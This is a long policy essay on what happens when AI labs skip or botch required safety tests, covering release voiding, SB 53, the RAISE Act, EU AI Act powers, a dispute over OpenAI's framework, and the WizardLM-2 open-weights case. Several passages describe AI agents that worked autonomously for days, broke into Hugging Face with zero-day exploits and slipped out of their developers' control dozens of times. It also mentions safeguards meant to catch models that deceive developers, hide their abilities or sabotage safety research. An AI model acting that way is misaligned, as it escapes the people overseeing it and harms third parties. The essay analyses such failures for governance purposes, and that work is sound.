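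The reasoning is that a company should not keep what it made from data it had no right to use. Deleting only that data would leave the company with most of the benefit, because the model has already learned from the data.

This doesn't extend easily to a testing failure. A lab trains a model before testing it, so the failure didn't help produce the model. The lab improperly gains an earlier launch and several months of revenue and user data. A closer equivalent would be to make the lab give up the conversations it collected during the invalid release, along with any later model it trained on them. Even that would be severe if the users had agreed to the collection and the model turned out to be safe.

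The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid comes closer. Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged many innocent customers. The FTC complained, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The settlement banned the company from using facial recognition for security in its shops for five years and made it delete the images it had collected and any models built from them.

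So a failure to test can contribute to a ban. But Rite Aid's staff had also followed, searched or accused customers, and the FTC's deletion order covered what had been made from the images. In 2024 the FTC accused the software company IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition was free of bias, and that settlement only restricted what the company could say. The case of a lab that skipped a test on a model that had hurt nobody would probably resemble IntelliVision's more than Rite Aid's.

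Deletion is also a poor response to missing evidence. It can't be reversed if the model later passes, and it destroys what investigators need to examine. A lab that voids a release should keep the model in secure storage.

### Two invented releases

Suppose a lab releases Model A after running every required test properly, with an outside evaluator watching. The system card comes out three weeks late because the staff writing it moved to another project.

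Under the first factor, the defect gives almost no reason to doubt the decision, because the people who approved the release had seen sound results. Under the second, withdrawing the model would disrupt its users for no benefit, because there is no test left to run. The decision should therefore stand. The lab still broke a promise and kept customers from checking its work for three weeks, so it should explain the delay and perhaps pay a penalty. If readers then find a serious fault in the tests, the lab should deal with that as a new failure.

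In Model B's case, however, a setting in the testing software cut off its answers after 200 words, so it could never finish a full set of instructions for making a biological weapon, and it scored very low. The lab launched it in good faith and noticed the mistake two months later, when millions of people were using it.

This defect is as serious as a testing failure can be, because the lab has no valid evidence on the risk the tests were meant to measure. It can't justify skipping the step, even though it did so unknowingly. The second factor is harder, since many businesses and a few hospitals now depend on the model.

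A formula can help to weigh the two factors together. The *Yale Law Journal* essay traces the *Allied-Signal* test back to the rules for temporary injunctions, which the judge Richard Posner once condensed into an inequality. The essay proposes using the same approach to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. Adapted to a model, the rule would be to withdraw it during the re-test if

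*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *K* is the expected harm from keeping a dangerous model in use until the re-test is over, and *W* is the cost of withdrawing a safe one. Suppose that a dangerous model would have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage in that time, so that *K* is $1 billion, and that withdrawing a safe model would cost its users $50 million. The values of *p* come from the earlier example.

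| | Chance that it is dangerous | Expected cost of keeping it | Expected cost of withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A, fully tested** | 1.1% | $11 million | $49 million |
| **A model with a rushed test** | 5.3% | $53 million | $47 million |
| **Model B, no valid test** | 10% | $100 million | $45 million |

The lab should keep Model A and withdraw Model B. In the case of the rushed test, the options are nearly tied. But the answer depends heavily on the chance of the disaster, which nobody knows. If it were 0.2% instead of 1%, keeping Model B would cost only $20 million on average, and under the formula the lab should leave it in use. A lab that wanted to keep its model could easily find a reason to choose the lower figure, so someone other than the lab should decide which figure to use.

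Blocking only detailed questions about biology would make the choice less sensitive to that guess. If the lab can do this reliably at a cost to users of $2 million, the block is worth having even at the lower figure. The lab should therefore void the full release of Model B and make a new, temporary decision that allows its use only with the block in place. If staff can't make the block work, the lab should withdraw the model, with a short extension for any hospital that has no safe alternative. The lab should then run a valid test and decide again whether to release the model in full.

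### Should voiding be automatic?

Under automatic voiding, any breach of the procedure would cancel the release, with no case-by-case judgment. A lab that knew it would lose its launch could not plan to launch first and test later, the strategy that worried the judges in the pipeline case. Customers and staff would know what to expect. The decision also would not depend on an argument held after launch, when the lab has the most money at stake and holds most of the evidence.

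But the rule would be far too blunt, because it would treat Model A and Model B the same way. It would also have voided any decision based on Anthropic's 2024 tests, which were only three days late. The rule would mostly hurt customers, who had no part in the failure.

Labs would also adapt. They write their own frameworks, so a lab that could lose a launch over any broken promise would make fewer and vaguer promises. Staff who noticed a small error would be under great pressure to keep quiet. A government could prevent the first problem by writing the rules itself, but then keeping trivial requirements out of them would matter even more.

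The incentive argument is also weaker for honest mistakes. The lab that released Model B did not know its test was invalid, so the threat of losing the launch could only have encouraged it to check its software more carefully. The better reason to void that release is that the lab has no evidence to support it, whether or not anyone was at fault.

Ideally, the lab would automatically void a release decision for any of a short list of failures that it names in advance. The list should include a required test for severe risk that nobody ran or that proves invalid, a required safeguard that was missing at launch, and a release that the responsible person never approved. If a test was merely rushed, the lab should restrict the model during the re-test and let an independent reviewer apply the two factors. Late paperwork should never void a release if the work behind it was sound.

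Labs will object that even a short list could make an important model unavailable overnight. The European approach to critical medicines addresses most of this objection, provided that someone other than the lab grants the extensions and each one has an end date. An extension should lapse if the lab has not produced valid results by that date.

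## Who can force a lab to act

If a lab promises to void a release after certain failures and then denies that one has happened, somebody outside the lab would have to make it act. California's attorney general and the European Commission already have some power to do this, and New York's attorney general will gain some in January 2027. The new state laws mainly provide for fines, whereas the Commission can make a lab take a model off the market.

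### Fines in America, withdrawal in Europe

California's SB 53 makes some of a lab's promises legally binding. A developer of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity. The same maximum applies to a missing document, an unreported incident or a misleading statement (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

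The attorney general doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, so the lab that rushed its biology tests in the earlier example could face a penalty. But the penalty section authorizes only monetary penalties. To make the lab re-test or withdraw the model, the attorney general would have to ask a court for an injunction under a broader law, such as the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. In an urgent case, a judge can grant a temporary injunction within days or weeks, but a full trial can take years.

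New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what they had first planned. The attorney general can seek these penalties, but the new office that receives incident reports will oversee the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

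The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026, when it gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a lab. If these are not enough to judge whether the lab has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and appoint outside experts to help. Under Article 93, it can then require the lab to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The lab normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, though the Commission can act sooner in an emergency.

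Article 93 might even let the Commission make a lab withdraw a model because its testing was defective. The Commission can make a lab reduce a risk only if the Commission's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A lab would argue in court that withdrawing a model without evidence of danger is disproportionate, and it might win. The Commission could more safely start with a temporary restriction that ends when the lab passes a valid test.

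| | What triggers the power | What the lab may face | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Breaking its own framework, failing to publish or report, or making misleading statements | Up to $1 million per violation | After a lawsuit |
| **California, older laws** | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive practices, or a public nuisance | An injunction and penalties | Days or weeks for a temporary order, much longer for a final one |
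| **New York, RAISE Act** | Similar failures to those in SB 53, from January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | After a lawsuit |
| **European Commission** | A breach of the AI Act, or a serious systemic risk | Restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Normally at least ten working days for an order, with no fixed deadline for a decision |

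The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. Gallagher points out that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A European fine of 3% would be about $600 million.

Suppose a lab can gain $70 million by skipping two weeks of tests. Even if it were certain to get a single $1 million fine, it would still be $69 million better off. With a $600 million fine, it would lose money on average by skipping the tests if its chance of having to pay were more than about 12%. A California court could raise the total by counting many violations, but the penalty section has no method for counting them.

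No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a withdrawal under its new powers. The first public test of SB 53 could have come only weeks after the law took effect.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for several protections at that level, including safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

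The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and therefore violated SB 53. OpenAI's own system card gave the allegation some support. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but according to Gallagher, it acknowledged on a later page that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company argued the safeguards applied only if a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified the intended meaning. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy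 in testing and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

This defence had a weak point, because OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests of related abilities. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

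Other critics denied that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI seemed to be blaming the wording instead of admitting it had not followed its plan. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the wording clear. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A lab can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

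OpenAI's reading is reasonable as a safety policy, since a model that can work alone for only a few minutes has fewer chances to act against its developers. But if OpenAI had always meant this, it could have written it into the framework before reaching the threshold. It instead published the clarification along with the model it exempts, which makes the clarification look a lot like a new exception.

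SB 53 does too little to hold a lab to its own safety framework. A lab that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, so it could apparently change a rule on the day of a launch and tell the public a month later. Contract law has a better approach. Courts often read ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, and it would be fair to read a framework the same way because the lab writes all of it.

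The Act's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements, not to breaches of the framework. If a court had rejected OpenAI's reading, the company could have owed a penalty even for an honest mistake, although a judge might have treated the breach as less severe.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, no official appears to have ruled publicly on whether OpenAI broke its framework.

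### Whether OpenAI had reached "Critical"

The Hugging Face intrusion started a similar argument about a higher threshold. OpenAI's framework rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged that if a model reached that level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met its Critical standard.

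Nolan (2026) reported on July 25, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, that several experts thought the models in the intrusion had crossed this line. Calvin thought the internal model appeared to meet the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits, which attack flaws not yet reported to the software's maker.

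But Johnston also saw that OpenAI could argue the threshold had not been met. It refers to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", which could mean that a model must also find the worst kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. It was unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face were severe enough.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. This was reasonable four days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, since it was still working out what had happened. But if a lab doesn't know whether a model has reached Critical, it should treat the model as Critical until it finds out. OpenAI did roughly this two weeks later, when it paused some work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that rating.

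The intrusion also weakened the defence that OpenAI used in February. The agents reportedly worked independently for days, which looks very much like long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Johnston therefore asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

### What a denial prevents

If OpenAI had accepted the Midas Project's reading in February, it would have had to add the missing safeguards and limit large-scale internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex until they worked. By denying the breach, it avoided both steps and any need to correct the system card. Critics could still object, but OpenAI held the best evidence about how long the model could work alone.

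The denial mattered less in July, because OpenAI stopped using the research model anyway. But OpenAI did not say whether the framework required it to stop. Because it had not acknowledged that the model was Critical, it could decide for itself when the danger had passed, rather than having to meet a published standard before continuing development.

Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a launch. A court could settle it afterwards, but probably too late. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by July, so even a ruling within five months might have concerned a model that many customers had already replaced.

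A lab could solve much of this problem by naming an outside referee in advance and accepting the referee's decision on whether a rule applied. Ten working days should usually be enough for the referee to decide. If the lab relied on an exception, it would have to show that the exception applied, and it would keep the disputed safeguard in place until the referee decided. Competitors or campaigners might file weak complaints to slow a launch, so the referee should be able to dismiss these within a day or two.

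### What the states demanded after the Hugging Face intrusion

Politico reported that the intrusion fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This seems right about disclosure, because the intrusion did not cause injury or damage on the scale the Act requires. It may be too broad about enforcement, because SB 53 also requires a lab's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The attorney general could still seek a penalty if OpenAI had broken that part of its framework.

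State officials mostly used their general powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI and told it to preserve its documents, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena weeks later. A preservation demand requires a company to keep evidence and a subpoena compels it to hand that evidence over, but neither restricts what the company can do with its models.

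California also had leverage from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated concessions that he said would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting, describes the agreement as binding and says it requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A promise to a state official is harder to change than a framework, because the company can't simply publish a new version.

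Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

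California sued OpenAI on November 16. The front page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its security was inadequate. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may not count the same kinds of event, but the gap suggests that a subpoena can reveal more than voluntary disclosure.

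Even so, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI "over a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). Other labs have had similar incidents, but that is a better reason to investigate them too than to leave OpenAI alone.

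The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop its risky practices. The lawsuit came four months after the intrusion, and a final order could take far longer. During those four months, OpenAI decided for itself which work to pause and when to resume it.

Florida had already taken a similar route in June, when it sued OpenAI over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. The state's Attorney General wants a court to stop the practices the state objects to and to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could deter an executive far more than a $1 million fine on the company.

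In November, four nonprofits asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on general business law because private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties. The nonprofits will normally have to show that they lost money or property because of the labs' conduct, which could be difficult if the risk they complain about has not yet harmed them.

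### What Congress might add

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the bill's terms.

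The proposals differ in whether officials could act when they know that a test was defective but not whether the model is dangerous.

| Proposal | What officials could do | Would a defective test be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Probably not, because the test would not have broken a federal standard |
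| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Decide whether to approve an advanced model before release, and block dangerous models | Probably before release, since officials could withhold approval. It is less clear afterwards |
| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft) | Place government evaluators inside labs, block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Perhaps not, but the evaluators might notice the defect before release |
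| **Anthropic's bill** | Block a model after showing a court that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No |

In the earlier example, Model B's biological weapons test was invalid because the software cut the model's answers short. To stop the release under Anthropic's bill, officials would have to prove that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. They would probably fail, because the only test that could have provided the evidence did not work. Worse testing by a lab would therefore make it harder for the government to stop a release.

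A good reason to involve a court is that an official with the power to block any model could use it to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. But a judge could guard against this without demanding proof of catastrophe. Officials could order a temporary restriction if a required test was missing or invalid, the lab could appeal within days, and the restriction would end once the model passed a valid test. A permanent block would require evidence that the model was dangerous.

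The MONITOR Act comes closest to this because it puts the burden on the lab, at least before release. It would be much more useful for dealing with process failures if officials could also suspend an approval that turned out to rest on an invalid test. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could help find such tests, but most of that Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

The three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic's bill would override some of them, though the company has called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a rule requiring proof of imminent danger, officials could lose their clearest power to penalise a lab for breaking its own framework.

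### The case against stronger powers

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best safety standards, and that technologists should take the lead. He thinks it may be a strength of SB 53 that it does not prescribe what a framework must require. Officials do sometimes get basic facts wrong. Pennsylvania's announcement, for example, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although OpenAI was using it only internally.

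Gallagher replies that even if officials shouldn't write the technical standards, neither should the companies that have to meet them. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. These bodies might compete by being lenient, as an auditor may be with a paying client, so the government would have to be willing to revoke their licences.

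Officials also need less expertise to find a process failure than to judge a model. An inspector can learn from a lab's records whether staff ran a required test, how long the test took and who approved the release. Deciding whether the test was valid is harder, but the government can hire specialists to do it, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

Another objection is that stricter rules protect large companies from smaller ones. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said OpenAI's proposal to monitor models in training could create a "moat" by raising costs for newer developers, though he accepted that such protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned California's governor that early-stage companies often cannot absorb these costs.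 SB 53 already meets much of this objection by applying its framework rules only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a stronger law could keep that threshold.

Large labs also complain about having to follow several sets of rules. In its letter to the governor, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating or contradicting the requirements of similar democratic governments, including those in the EU's Code of Practice. The request is sensible when a lab would have to write the same report twice. But a second regulator can be useful if the first is slow or lacks the power to restrict a model.

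The most worrying objection is that a lab will promise less if it can be punished for breaking its promises. This has arguably happened already. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It was much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic loosened two months later.

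Larger fines would make this problem worse if labs could still choose what to promise. SB 53 requires a lab's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but that approach can be weak. Legislators should set minimum duties before they raise the penalties. They could require every large lab to test for a short list of severe risks, keep dated records of each test, and restrict the model if a required test turns out to be missing or invalid. Labs could still promise more in their frameworks, but these duties would apply however vaguely the frameworks were written.

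## Which remedies still work once a model is in use

A regulator can order a lab to withdraw a model, but the order only works on copies that somebody still controls. The lab can withdraw a model within hours if only its staff use it, but nobody can recall one that thousands of strangers have downloaded. A remedy that takes six months may also come too late, because the lab may have replaced the model by then.

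### Five forms of release

A lab can keep a model for its own staff, offer a limited preview to selected customers, or open it to the public as a hosted model. Other companies can build a hosted model into their products, so people use it without dealing with the lab. Or the lab can publish the model's weights for anyone to download.

A model may pass through several of these stages. In June 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to customers that the US government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Within two weeks, the White House had cleared a general release after technical testing, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

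| | Internal use only | Limited preview | Public hosted model | Built into customers' products | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investigation** | Works well, because the lab has all the records | Works well, because the lab can question every customer | Works, but there are far more records to search | Works partly, because customers hold some of the records | Works for the lab's decision, but the lab can't see how people use their copies |
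| **Re-testing** | Works well, because a pause affects only staff | Works well, because a pause affects few customers | Works if the lab restricts use in the meantime | Works, but customers' own tools may add abilities that need testing too | Shows how dangerous the model is, but can't stop anyone using it |
| **Disclosure** | Reaches staff easily, but outsiders may hear nothing | Works very well, because the lab can contact every customer | Works partly, because many users won't read a notice | Works partly, because customers may not tell their own users | Works partly, because the lab doesn't know who has a copy |
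| **Rollback or restriction** | Works within hours | Works within hours, on a short list of accounts | Works within hours, but disrupts many people | Works, but may break products | Fails for existing copies, though it slows new downloads |
| **Voiding** | Works, because staff can return to an older model | Works, because few people depend on the model yet | Works if the lab also stops the use | Works, if critical customers can get extensions | Mostly symbolic, because people can carry on |
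| **Outside enforcement** | Difficult, because officials may not know the model exists | Works if a customer or official notices the failure | Works well, because one order covers every user | Works, but also hits customers who did nothing wrong | Can punish the lab, but can't recall the model |

The limited preview is the easiest case because the lab knows who every customer is, and few will have built anything important on the model yet.

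Remedies are almost as easy to apply when a model is in internal use, and re-testing can work especially well there because staff see the failures themselves. OpenAI reports that it built tests from the misbehaviour of its long-running model, and that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Enforcement is the weak point, because outsiders can't object to a model they don't know about.

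A lab can withdraw a public hosted model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government, worried about a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored access on July 1.

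A lab that had admitted a process failure would face the same practical limits as Anthropic, although nobody had admitted one in this case. Anthropic could switch the model off for all its users but not for only some of them, because it didn't know enough about who they were. A lab that wants the option of a narrower restriction has to collect that information in advance. Many businesses also used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists access through those three services as still to be restored. A lab's plan for withdrawing a model should cover these routes too.

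### How much use a remedy can still prevent

An example with invented numbers shows why timing matters. Suppose people use a hosted model evenly for 180 days before the lab retires it. On day 30, the lab admits that it never properly ran one of its safety tests. The table shows how much of the model's total use each of three responses would prevent if the model turns out to be dangerous.

| What the lab does | Days in use | Share of total use avoided |
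|---|---|---|
| Withdraws the model on day 30 | 30 | 83% |
| Re-tests for 60 days with the model in use, then withdraws it | 90 | 50% |
| Admits the failure only on day 120, and withdraws the model that day | 120 | 33% |

On day 30, the lab can still prevent 150 days of use. If it leaves the model running during the re-test, it loses 60 of those days, or 40% of the benefit, even if it runs the right test and acts on the result at once. If it also waited until day 120 to admit the failure, the 60-day re-test would end on the day it retired the model and would prevent no use at all.

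Real use is rarely spread evenly over time. If customers join gradually, most of the use comes late, and a slow remedy prevents more of it than the table shows. Misuse may come earlier, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs them only once and may ask in the first week.

If a lab suspends a model for 60 days before retesting it and the model then passes, users will have lost a third of the model's total use for nothing. In the earlier example, only about one in twenty models that had passed a rushed test would fail a proper one, so a lab that always suspended its model would do so needlessly about 20 times for each dangerous model it caught. A full suspension is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a day's use of a model that would fail is, on average, at least 20 times the benefit from a day's use of one that would pass.

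That could easily be true if the missing test was for biological weapons, but it almost certainly isn't if it was for rudeness. A narrower measure makes the choice much easier. If the lab can contain the risk by blocking 1% of what people use the model for, a needless restriction does a hundredth as much harm.

The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, and how much of that was necessary is debatable. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that government agencies had tested the model and approved its launch only days before its release (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The suspension did have some use. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, a government testing unit evaluated both the original and the updated safeguards before the model came back. The AI Safety Newsletter's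 *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says that the problem behind the restrictions has been addressed. But most users had nothing to do with the problem, and blocking the risky cybersecurity requests might have spared them the interruption.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing a model immediately still leaves some consequences in place. People may already have acted on what the model told them. A company may be running software that the model wrote, with a security flaw that nobody has noticed, and someone who obtained dangerous instructions before the withdrawal still has them. If the lab hosted the model, it can search its records for the affected conversations and warn the affected customers. When it discovers the failure, it should therefore suspend routine deletion of those records as far as privacy law allows.

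Other developers may also have trained models on the withdrawn model's answers, which is a common way to build a model cheaply. Those models may have picked up its faults. The original lab often does not know who has done this, so it can only publish a description of the fault and hope that other developers check for it.

The lab's later models can have the same problem. The technical error that let Anthropic's scoring programs see its models' reasoning affected three models, two of which were already public, so withdrawing one would not have fixed the others. OpenAI took this into account after the Hugging Face intrusion and stopped using both its research model and the models derived from it.

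Failures are hardest to remedy when a model's weights are open, because people keep the model and any versions they have modified, and the developer can't see what they do with them.

### The model that Microsoft deleted

In April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted them a few hours later. In a Twitter post reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing and was quickly completing it. It said it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process. According to a news report quoted by Slashdot, an employee said Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any model before publication and tested for harmful abilities such as creating violent or disturbing content.

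Microsoft's response was excellent by industry standards. The team admitted the failure within days, withdrew the model immediately and started the missing test. Withdrawing a hosted model would have ended nearly all use of it, but several people had already downloaded this model's files and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

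People are still downloading copies of WizardLM-2. On Ollama, a service for downloading models and running them on a personal computer, total downloads doubled from about 308,000 in January 2025 to about 615,000 in April 2026. One person can download a model several times, so the number of users is probably much lower. A compressed copy of the smaller version takes up 4.1 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. A single re-upload of the largest version, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still getting almost 10,000 downloads a month in July 2026.

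That page also lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the files. Microsoft would therefore have struggled to demand the files back, even from people it could identify. A developer could instead write a licence that ends if the developer announces a safety recall. Honest companies would then have a legal reason to stop using the model, though people who meant harm would ignore the recall.

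The missing test probably mattered little here, since a model that writes offensive text is not a severe danger. But copies of the model would have spread the same way if the team had forgotten a test for biological weapons.

### What a developer of open weights can still do

A developer can ask hosting sites to remove the model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but note that determined people can still get a copy from someone who saved or re-uploaded it.

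10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the best figures on how copies spread. It identified 3,471 original models with their safety training deliberately removed, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, usually to make it run on cheaper hardware. Other accounts had published about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

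10a Labs concludes that removing the original producer's files does little to reduce availability. Its main example is an account that had published 936 compressed copies and later disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says these copies persist elsewhere but does not report how many it found. It also used an AI model to classify the files and did not measure the model's accuracy, so the totals are approximate.

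Removing a model from one site can also just move it to another. After the image-model site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Removal can still help. Three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so a developer that quickly contacted a few large accounts and sites could get many of the easily available copies taken down. There is no public sign that Microsoft asked Ollama or Hugging Face to take down the re-uploads of WizardLM-2, so that case doesn't show how well a serious effort would work.

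Large open models are also easier to withdraw from use than small ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running or retraining the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many people therefore use them through hosting companies, which can stop offering them. One such company, OctoAI, had put WizardLM-2 online before Microsoft deleted it. OctoAI then ran its own toxicity tests and published the results. Open weights have the advantage that anyone can run the test the developer missed, although a company offering the model to its customers is not a neutral tester.

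A developer can also publish a warning and a patched version. A business that uses the model has good reason to install the patch, but nobody can force it to, and someone planning an attack will keep the old version. If the patch only trains the model to refuse more requests, people can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues think it is more durable to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But that requires training a new model, which is much more work than patching the existing one.

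A warning about a flaw in an open-weights model needs more care than one about a hosted model. A lab can restrict a hosted model before it tells the public what is wrong, but anyone who reads a warning about open weights can look for the flaw in their own copy. The developer should still disclose publicly that a test was missing, but share the details only with people who can defend against the danger.

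Helping those people is probably the most useful thing left to do. If the re-test shows that the model is good at finding security flaws, the developer can run it on widely used software and report the flaws to the companies responsible, ideally before attackers find them. If the danger is biological, the developer can tell companies that make DNA to order which kinds of sequence the model might help someone design, so that they can screen orders better. These measures make the copies of the model less dangerous, although the copies remain in circulation.

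### Keeping the weights back at first

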